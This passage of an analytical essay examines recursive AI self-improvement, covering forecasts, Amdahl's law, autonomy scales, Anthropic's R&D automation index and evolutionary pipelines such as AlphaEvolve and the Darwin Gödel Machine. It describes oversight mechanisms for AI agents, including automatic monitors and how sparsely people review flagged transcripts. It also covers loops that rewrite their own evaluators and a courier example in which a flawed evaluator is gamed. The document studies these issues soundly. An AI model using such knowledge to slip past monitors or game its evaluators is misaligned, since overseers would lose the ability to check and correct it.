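*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, comes close to this view. It describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls and today's AI abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends entirely on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find better ways to use it. Favaro and Clark think AI development is probably heading toward the second.

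Much of their evidence is about speed. AI wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Its staff now have so much code to check that human review has become a bottleneck.

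All of this fits the pace view, but Anthropic says that people also still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, and those choices can change what a laboratory builds. In one of its experiments, AI agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, though their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem those experiments addressed and written the scoring rules.

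Clark also discusses both speed and direction in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. He calls the coming acceleration "the big story", then says organizations need tools to verify that the systems' work is correct and matches human intentions.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues hope that self-improving AI could turn science from "a human-paced process into an autonomously accelerating one". Taken alone, the phrase suggests that people affect only the speed of progress. But they also argue that a fixed, hand-designed improver can improve a system only within the boundaries of its own design. Those boundaries limit which versions the system can ever reach, however long it runs. They add that their experiments don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

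The think-tank essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicts that each leading AI company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. Describing AI systems as extra staff assumes that they would do what human staff would have done, only more of it.

### Forecasts that treat people as a speed factor

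The assumption is easiest to see in forecasts, because they have to express human involvement as a number. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people would need to get from one AI milestone to the next without help from AI, then shortens that time using a "progress multiplier". If a company using AI makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in five without AI, the multiplier is 5.

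| Stage | Median time for people alone | Multiplier at the start |
|---|---|---|
| From a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, unless the first coder is already good enough | 5 |
| From there to an AI researcher far beyond any human | 19 years | 25 |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 |

The times for people working alone add up to 118 years. Because the multiplier keeps rising, the median forecast for reaching all the milestones is about one year. People working alone would reach the same milestones in the same order and build the same superintelligence, but more than a century later.

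Kokotajlo and Lifland think people do more than cause delay. In their main scenario, elite scientists come up with research ideas and direct large teams of coding agents to carry them out. But the calculation has no term for what would happen if the scientists had different ideas.

Their later forecast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), partly fixes this. It separates coding from research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A team with better taste makes more progress from each experiment. But the model still measures that progress on one scale, so it represents a poor choice of direction as lost time.

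The view that people only set the pace is reasonable if the only question is when AI will reach a given level of ability. A researcher who keeps choosing bad experiments will reach that level later. The view stops being reasonable when two systems at the same level could differ in a way people care about, such as how reliably they follow instructions, because a forecast with a single scale can't represent a choice between them.

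### What a human step costs

Suppose people originally take a share h of the time in each cycle, and everything else becomes k times faster. If the steps happen one after another, the speed-up is:

```
speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 - h)/k)
```

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a cycle takes 100 hours and people account for 10 of them, h is 0.1. Making the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster reduces them to 1.8 hours. The cycle then takes 11.8 hours, a speed-up of about 8.5. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the 10 human hours, so the speed-up can never pass 10.

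| | Human hours | Machine hours | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| Machine work 50 times faster | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Half of the human work handed over as well | 5 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| All of the human work handed over | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The last two rows assume that machines also do the former human work 50 times faster. Handing over the first five human hours saves 4.9 hours per cycle, as does handing over the last five. But the first handover makes the cycle 1.7 times faster, while the second makes it about 3.5 times faster because the rest of the cycle takes so little time. At the beginning, when machines were slow, handing over all ten human hours would have made the cycle only 1.1 times faster.

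A company therefore has the strongest reason to remove its last human step when everything else is already fast. That step may also be the last point at which anyone can change the system's direction. The formula can't be used to decide whether removing it is worthwhile, because h measures only how long people take. A reviewer who spends ten hours signing forms affects the formula's result as much as one who spends ten hours choosing between two designs.

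METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, bases its forecast *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) on the version of the law in which automated tasks take no time. The speed-up is then 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. METR estimates that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. If f reached 99%, the speed-up would be 100. In this model, people do only the tasks that AI has not automated, and some of those always remain.

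That hundredfold gain applies only to labor. In METR's model, research output also depends on computing power, and labor has a small exponent. If the exponent is 0.25, which is within the range METR uses, a hundredfold increase in effective labor raises research output only about 3.2 times unless computing power grows too.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar allowance. They suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster. They get the fivefold figure from a more detailed breakdown, but the simple formula gives the same answer if about 19% of the original work stays at its old speed. Part of that 19% is time spent waiting for experiments to run, which removing the researchers wouldn't shorten.

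Their larger multipliers are more controversial. The discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post criticizing the forecast, includes an example with 200 research activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow and progress can speed up at most 100 times, well short of 250. A commenter replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at all the research, so no slow human activities would remain. The critic agreed that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

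The same commenter thought computing power might still be a bottleneck, but that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of it more than 100 times as useful. If that is right, it counts against the view that people only set the pace, because when someone's judgment about experiments has even a fraction of that effect, it matters much more to the loop than the hours they take.

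### When the claim would be true

People set only the pace if the loop would accept the same changes in the same order without them. In Lu's notation, the selection rule J must return the same version in every cycle whether or not a person takes part.

Suppose a law firm has an agent that summarizes court judgments. An improver proposes one change at a time, each based on the current version of the agent. A program keeps any change that raises the agent's score, which starts at 50 out of 100. The firm could run this loop without a reviewer, with a reviewer who accepts everything, or with one who rejects the first change.

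| Cycle | No reviewer | Reviewer accepts everything | Reviewer rejects the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuse passages from old summaries: 56 | The same: 56 | Rejected: 50 |
| 2 | Collect more old summaries: 59 | The same: 59 | Read each judgment twice: 54 |
| 3 | Search the collection better: 60 | The same: 60 | Check each summary against the judgment: 63 |

The reviewer who accepts everything takes two days to review each change. After three cycles, the firm has the same agent it would have had without her, but six days later, so she has only set the pace.

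The other reviewer worries that the agent will copy a fact from the wrong case, so he rejects the first change. The improver then has no collection of old summaries to extend, and it proposes something else. His rejection leaves the score six points lower at first but higher by the third cycle, though it could just as easily have ended up lower. Either way, the firm gets a different agent, and the difference doesn't depend on how long he took to decide.

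Not every rejection has this effect. If the improver proposes the same change again and the reviewer accepts it, the rejection has caused little more than a delay. Perhaps every sequence of changes eventually produces much the same agent. Reviewers would then affect the intermediate versions and the timing, but not the final result. Someone who holds the pace view could fall back on this weaker claim, but they would need evidence that different sequences do produce much the same agent.

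Even a reviewer who accepts every change can affect which changes are proposed, as well as delaying them. An improver instructed to write for a human reader may propose smaller and simpler changes than it otherwise would. If the firm switches to a newer language model during those six days, the third change will come from a different improver.

### The replacement test

One way to test the condition is to replace the person with automatic acceptance and compare the results. Everything else stays the same, including the acceptance rule, but a change that passes the rule goes in without a human decision.

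Accepting everything shows whether the engineer's job makes any difference, whereas putting an automatic test in her place at the second bank would show whether a program can do the job.

If the person's presence doesn't affect the proposals, researchers can start from the first rejection, because until then both loops have accepted the same changes. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so even two runs without a reviewer would diverge. Researchers therefore need several runs with a reviewer and several without, and they have to check whether the two groups differ by more than the runs within each group do.

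They should compare the agents after the same number of cycles. If they compare them after the same number of days, the loop without a person will have run more cycles and may score higher for that reason alone. The scores should come from tests that weren't used for selection. Examining the agents' code would also help, since two quite different designs can get the same score.

If the groups don't differ, the person set only the pace of that loop; otherwise the person also changed its direction, for better or worse. A finding of no difference would apply only to that reviewer and that improver, because a reviewer who had nothing worth rejecting this year might see a harmful proposal next year.

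In a related comparison, Anthropic researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

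These results count against the idea that people only set the pace of research. Using the models' suggestions would often have changed the direction of the work. The change was frequently an improvement where the person had gone wrong, but usually not where the person had chosen well. The comparison is much weaker than a replacement test because nobody continued the sessions from the models' suggestions to see where they led, and a Claude model did the judging.

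### Would progress without people keep accelerating?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that automation alone doesn't guarantee that AI would improve faster and faster. Some people expect this continuing acceleration, rather than a single jump in speed, if the human steps are removed.

They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress in AI speeds up as AI gets better, even when the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model this happens when a product of three quantities is greater than 1:

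```
return to research
  × response of research effort to better AI
  × response of AI capability to better algorithms   >  1
```

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using data on how AI scores rise with the computing power used in training. This assumes that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power.

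There is almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, which is how much research effort rises when AI improves. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, this quantity has to exceed roughly 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

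Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and had made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a doubling would give only about 4% per point.

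On this rough calculation, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the recent figure is probably higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Removing human reviewers might strengthen the feedback if useful AI-written changes are waiting for review. It wouldn't provide more computing power or better data, two of the other bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. People outside the laboratory also affect how much computing power is available. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

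A fully automated loop can stall for the same reason as one with a slow human reviewer. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but it can barely improve further until AI makes progress on the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others.

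They also think that progress is more likely to accelerate in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in the broad range of abilities that matter to the economy. This is another reason to doubt that people affect only the pace. If researchers would have put some of their effort into abilities harder to test, a laboratory without them could progress faster and produce a more lopsided system.

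### If AI judgment improves

Someone who holds the pace view can accept that people steer today but argue that they won't for long. Anthropic suggests that research taste might be "just another AI capability", which systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. It also argues that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI likewise acquires research taste after taking over coding, and human researchers eventually become obsolete.

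The rise from 51% to 64% in five months supports this expectation. The 20% result suggests that AI was still far from matching people at their best.

Better AI judgment could end the human role in steering, but it wouldn't show that people had only been setting the pace. Suppose the law firm replaces its skeptical reviewer with an AI system that does just as well on every test the firm can think of. The system might still accept the reused passages he rejected, which would give the firm a different agent. The AI system would be steering the loop in his place. To change only the speed, it would have to reach the same verdicts he did.

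Verdicts are most likely to match when a question has a right answer, such as whether a program runs correctly. They are least likely to match when the answer depends on what somebody privately wants, as in Lu's example, because better research judgment can't reveal what that person wants.

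## The view that autonomy comes in degrees

The fourth view is that autonomy comes in degrees. When people do some parts of a loop and the system does others, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the whole loop is "self-improvement" leaves out most of the relevant information. Sienicki and Sienicki ask a more useful question, which is how much of the loop runs without people, and which parts.

Most attempts to measure a system's autonomy assign it a single level on a scale. Researchers have proposed several such scales, which measure different things.

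### A scale based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them with the example of a user who asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

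At level 1 the user is an operator. The user plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might keep the data analysis, leave the reading to the agent, and take over any of the agent's tasks if it gets stuck. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences as it goes. The user can pause the agent or request changes but may have no means of taking over. The user is an approver at level 4 and only an observer at level 5.

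Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a decision that developers make, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent operates at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised on simple tasks. In a self-improvement loop, a company can therefore raise the level immediately by removing an approval step, without changing the AI.

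They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. The same distinction applies to an improver's search space. If neither is supervised, an improver that can reword one instruction is as autonomous as one that can rewrite the whole scaffold, though the second can do far more.

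Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that waits for another AI's approval therefore has limited autonomy on their scale, even if no person is involved.

### Scales made for self-improvement

The user's role says nothing about whether the agent's work makes the agent better. Chen and colleagues built their classification for that purpose, and it has two axes. The first is what the system improves:

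| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in use | An agent revises its answers or its scaffold | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model learns from material it wrote | 340 |
| The evaluator | A system gets better at judging answers | 318 |
| The research process | An AI proposes and runs experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers in the survey cover theory, limits and safety.

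The second axis is loop closure, which has three degrees. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, tests or other automatic signals judge the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes without human review. Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop. Chen and colleagues found few closed loops, and they consider the most consequential kind to be one that rewrites its own evaluator and so changes the definition of "better".

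Their map is limited because keyword rules sorted the papers and one person corrected the mistakes. It may also be missing the most autonomous loops, because AI companies publish only some of what they do.

Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler five-stage scale from Anthropic. People write all the code at the first stage, use chatbots to help at the second, and hand whole coding tasks to agents at the third. Agents delegate work to other agents at the fourth stage, and design and train their successors at the fifth. Most of the surveyed research belongs to the third and fourth stages.

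*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks systems on five levels, from AI that carries out improvements to AI that improves the improvement process. Lu, who discusses the scale, highlights its division of level 5 into two. A system reaches *structural* level 5 when its successors inherit and use a change to the improvement mechanism. It reaches *effective* level 5 only when an independent assessment also shows that the successors are better on comparable budgets.

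Suppose an agent rewrites its improver and the next 20 versions all use the new one, which puts the system at structural level 5. Researchers then give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and 100 hours of computing time each, and both produce an agent that solves 60% of the tasks on an outside test. The new improver is no better than the old one, so the system hasn't reached effective level 5. The engineer at the second bank ran a comparison like this, but to fully meet the standard she would also need an assessment independent of the bank's own test.

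Separating the structural part from the effective part is useful because the structural part is much easier to establish. Anyone with access to the code can check whether later versions use a new improver, but establishing the effective part takes a controlled experiment.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied a scale to its own AI research and development, using levels from the research organization Epoch AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of that work AI performs.

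Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. Its entries are too vague for tracking AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could be nearly anything. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rated each task from 0 to 5:

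| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 ("collaborates") | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 ("leads") | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the outputs |
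| 5 ("autonomous") | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic rated its work by examining internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. A model might give AI too much credit, and written records may miss decisions that people made in conversation. Either error would raise the index.

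Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August, when it led or collaborated on more than 90%. The difference, more than 64%, was at level 3, where people still make the decisions and assemble the results. No measured part of the work reached level 5.

At level 4 a person still supervises the task and approves the output, so the 26% is not the share of AI development that runs without people. The rise since February means that people at Anthropic moved from making decisions throughout a task to giving an instruction and judging the result. That is a large change in how much people do, but it makes no difference to someone who thinks human selection disqualifies a loop, because people still do the selecting.

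"Supervises" also covers a wide range of human oversight. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action first and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Engineers also supervise the agents they assign tasks to, so those 50 transcripts aren't the only work people check. But two tasks at level 4 could differ greatly in how much of the agent's work a person sees.

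Level 5 is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's wording describes doing a given task from end to end. In Mint's account of Anthropic's index, an AI at level 5 would also identify the problem and determine what work it required. An agent that always solves, without help, the problems people give it would reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but not under Mint's account.

### One loop on three scales

Suppose a ferry company has an agent that draws up crew rosters. Managers set the goal of reducing overtime and collect 300 past weeks as test cases. Every night for a month, an AI improver rewrites the agent's scaffold, and a program keeps the new version if it produces less overtime on the test cases. The improver never changes. At the end of the month, the operations manager decides whether to use the final version.

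On Feng and colleagues' scale, she is an approver, so the loop is at level 4. Chen and colleagues would say she is "on the loop", the middle of their three degrees. On Duan and colleagues' proposed scale, the loop is below level 5 because the improvement process stays the same.

The disagreements appear when the company changes one thing at a time:

| Version of the loop | User's role | Loop closure | Improvement process |
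|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Approver (4 of 5) | Human on the loop (2 of 3) | Below level 5 |
| The manager only watches | Observer (5 of 5) | Closed (3 of 3) | Below level 5 |
| Another AI agent orders and approves the new version | Approver (4 of 5) | Closed (3 of 3) | Below level 5 |
| The manager approves, and the agent's lasting changes to its improver carry over | Approver (4 of 5) | Human on the loop (2 of 3) | Structural level 5 |

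When the manager stops approving, the loop reaches the top of the first two scales but doesn't move on the third. When the agent starts to change its improver, the loop moves only on the third. This is why the two banks got opposite verdicts.

The two scales give different results for the third row. No person takes part, so the loop is closed, but the agent still has to wait for approval from its user, which is now a machine. Both results follow from reasonable definitions. The user's role is the right measure of how freely this one agent acts, while the other scale is better for judging whether people have any say.

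The level also depends on the period considered. On any single night, nobody takes part in the loop as first described, so the manager would count as an observer. She would count as an approver only over the whole month.

### What a single level leaves out

A second ferry company copies the first one's loop but writes three tests, for overtime, last-minute changes and complaints from the crew. Each night the agent chooses which test results to try to improve. The manager still approves the final version, so the loop is rated at the same level for the user's role and the same degree of closure as the original. But the agent now makes much of the decision about what a good roster is, which the first company made itself.

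Chen and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in their own classification. Both of their axes take the objective as given, so neither records whether it is still the right one. They also mention that if a system improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research method, the classification puts it in three separate places without recording that one system did all three in sequence.

An autonomy level can leave out the choice of goals, which may be the most important choice. Anthropic says that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags far behind them in choosing goals. It compares this to a career in which a new employee gets a broken export button to fix, a more experienced one gets a slow network to investigate, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI that led every task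 of the first two kinds would have a high average level of autonomy, even though people would still decide what the work was for.

An average also depends on how someone divides the work. Suppose a laboratory lists four tasks and AI leads one of them, writing experiment code, or 25% of the tasks. If the laboratory then splits that task into writing, testing and documenting code, AI leads three tasks out of six, or 50%, although nobody is working any differently. Weighting tasks by the time they take would fix this, but a task that AI speeds up would then count for less. Epoch AI tries to split a task only when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, which still takes judgment.

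#### Are the levels in order?

A scale of autonomy requires that any two loops can be ranked. Loop X is more autonomous than loop Y if the system makes every choice in X that it makes in Y, and at least one more. But in some pairs, each loop leaves a different choice to a person. In one, a person might pick a new goal each week and accept whatever the system produces, while in the other the goal never changes and a person approves every version. Ranking these two requires deciding whether choosing goals matters more than choosing versions.

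A small calculation gives an idea of how common this is. Take the ten choices in a loop, from the goal to the stopping point, and record only whether a person or the system makes each one:

```
possible loops:            2^10 = 1,024
pairs of different loops:  1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776
pairs with a clear order:  3^10 - 2^10 = 58,025
```

The last line works because each choice in a pair with a clear order has three possibilities: the system makes it in both loops, in neither, or only in the more autonomous one. That gives 3^10 combinations, and subtracting 2^10 removes those in which the two loops are identical. Only about 11% of pairs have a clear order, and the ranking of the rest depends on how much weight each choice gets.

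Real loops aren't spread evenly over the possibilities, so the true share could be much higher. If every developer handed over the ten choices in the same order, starting with running the tests and ending with setting the goal, all loops could be ranked in a single order and describing each by one level would lose no information. The comparison with a career suggests such an order, and Anthropic's five stages more or less assume one. Experiments don't always follow it. In one setting that Qu and colleagues tried, people gave the system no direction but still wrote the acceptance rule.

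This is the main point of dispute between people who prefer a scale and those who don't. A scale summarizes autonomy well as long as the handover usually follows the same order, but less well as self-improvement loops become more varied.

#### Levels and gains

A loop can have a high level of autonomy and still achieve little. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which set out his three levels of self-improvement, gives the example of a program that makes other programs more efficient and can be run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%. After a few more passes, the gains reach zero. No person needs to take part, so the loop is closed even in the later passes that accomplish nothing.

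A lower degree of autonomy sometimes works better. Chen and colleagues describe early attempts to have language models criticize and correct their own reasoning without any outside signal. These attempts largely failed, and the corrections could make the answers worse. Nearly all the newer systems in the survey rely on external checks, such as running the code or looking up the facts. Chen and colleagues call this shift, which is one degree down on the loop-closure axis, "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

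The same gap between level and gain appears at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The share of work that Claude leads had grown at least 26-fold in six months. These figures cover different periods, but they would measure different things even over the same period, because AI can take over many tasks that were never holding the research back.

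Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the findings. According to him, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This conclusion is about particular tasks, which can't be identified from the 26% figure. It will be hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

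### Recording each choice

The alternative to a level is a profile, which lists the choices in a loop and records who makes each one and how often. Here is part of one for the two ferry companies:

| Choice | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People, once | The agent, every night, from three options |
| Tests | People, once | People, once |
| Search space | People, once | People, once |
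| Acceptance | A program, by a rule that people wrote | The same |
| Use of the final version | The manager, monthly | The same |
| Changes to the improver | None | None |

The difference that the two scales missed is in the first row. A profile also separates a choice people made before the run from one they make in every cycle, a distinction that a level usually blurs. And people can use a profile without agreeing on whether goals matter more than approvals.

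It can also serve people who hold the other views. Someone who thinks continuing human selection disqualifies a loop can check the rows for acceptance and final use, and someone who thinks only a changing improver matters can check the last row. They will still disagree about the word "self-improvement", but they can agree on the facts about a given loop, which they couldn't do from a rating like "level 4" alone.

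Epoch AI's list was already a profile, since it rated each of more than sixty tasks separately. The index turns such ratings into the share of work at each level. Publishing the ratings for each task as well would show whether Claude led in choosing experiments or mostly in writing the code to run them. Publishing them might also help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for the redactions in METR's report.

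Profiles have drawbacks too. Forecasters can't draw a trend line through sixty ratings, though Epoch AI hopes that an improved version of its list will lead to a measure they can extrapolate. The list can also go out of date. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write memos for one another as human researchers do, and that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. A profile based on human jobs would then include some rows that no longer matter and miss new kinds of work.

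A profile also doesn't show how much a choice affected the result, which takes a replacement test to find out. The law firm's reviewer who accepted everything and the one who rejected the first change would have identical entries, "a person, every cycle", although only the second reviewer's choice affected how the agent turned out.

A level of autonomy is still useful when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves. A certificate needs a threshold even if autonomy comes in degrees, but the threshold could apply to particular choices rather than to an overall level. For example, the certifying body could require that a person set the goal and approve the final version, and let the developers decide how many of the other choices to leave to the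 system.

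## What people decided in the evolutionary pipelines

ADAS, AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and AIDE² come up repeatedly in arguments about self-improving AI. All four are evolutionary pipelines, which develop programs by variation and selection. Their developers have published enough about the rules to examine each pipeline choice by choice. ADAS leaves the least to the machine and AIDE² arguably the most, though the order of DGM and AIDE² depends on which choices matter more.

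### ADAS

Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune published in 2025, uses one AI agent to design others. According to Zhang and colleagues' paper on the DGM, a "meta-agent" writes an agent, a program scores that agent on a benchmark, and the meta-agent uses the results to write the next one. The designed agents improve, but the meta-agent stays the same.

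Hu, Lu and Clune also worked on the DGM, and the team rebuilt the ADAS approach there for comparison. Each cycle of the rebuilt version has four steps:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of coding agents.
2. The original agent, which the researchers wrote, edits a copy of the parent's code.
3. A program scores the new agent on a coding benchmark.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive.

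The best agent from this process solved 39% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the starting agent. Most of the progress came early. The starting agent wrote every change, even after the archive contained a better coding agent. The AI decided what each change contained, while the researchers had decided everything else, including which agent would write the changes.

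### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May. It combines two Gemini language models, a fast one that tries many ideas and a stronger one that makes more considered suggestions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes "an autonomous pipeline" of models whose task is to improve an algorithm. The algorithm normally belongs to a user with a problem to solve, so AlphaEvolve usually isn't changing itself.

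The pipeline runs autonomously only after someone has set it up. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, sets out the steps:

1. A programmer supplies instructions for the task, a first version of the code, and an evaluator that scores later versions.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and prompts from a pool.
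3. The language models propose changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores and ranks them.
5. Correct programs near the top of the ranking go into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

A database that kept only the highest scorers could soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve uses techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are groups of programs that evolve mostly apart, and MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. Google built these techniques into the system, but the evaluator is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

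#### Why it needs an evaluator

A language model can produce plausible changes that don't make a program faster or a mathematical construction valid, so AlphaEvolve needs scores to rank the programs. Without them, good changes wouldn't accumulate. The scoring has to be automatic for the loop to run faster than a person can read code. In Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a mathematical discovery made with AI counts as confirmed only if a computer checks the proof or a human expert certifies the result.

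The evaluator also determines what the system optimizes for. Suppose a courier company wants a program that packs parcels into vans. The company's evaluator counts the parcels that fit, but nobody remembered to make it check whether parcels overlap. The top-scoring programs will soon put every parcel in the same corner. Someone at the company has to notice the problem, add the missing check and start another run.

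*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring that would guide the system to valid solutions.

#### Gains in Google's own computing

The argument for calling AlphaEvolve self-improving is that Gemini models write its changes, and Google has used it to improve the computing behind its own models. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in the company's data centers, which recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It also made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Live in the Future's *Google's Algorithm-Writing AI Improved the Model That Powers It. Nobody Noticed* makes this argument in its title.

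That title overstates the figures, which come from Google itself. They show that Gemini became faster to train, but not that it became better at anything. If making this code 23% faster cut total training time by 1%, then by Amdahl's law the code had taken up only about 5% of that time. A 100-day training run would be one day shorter, and ten successive savings of that size would shorten it by less than 10%.

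A feedback loop is still possible, because cheaper training could lead to a better Gemini, which could write better changes for AlphaEvolve. But that loop depends on people to decide which code to optimize, whether to adopt the result and what to train next. Srikanth and colleagues also point out that in systems of this type, the search improves a solution to a problem, while the procedure that drives the search remains largely hand-designed.

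### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM replaces the fixed designer in ADAS with coding agents that edit themselves. Zhang and colleagues chose to measure programming skill because they assume that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself.

They started with a deliberately simple agent. It had a frozen language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each of the 80 iterations then produced a new agent:

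1. A program picks a parent from the archive, using a formula that favors high scores and few children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
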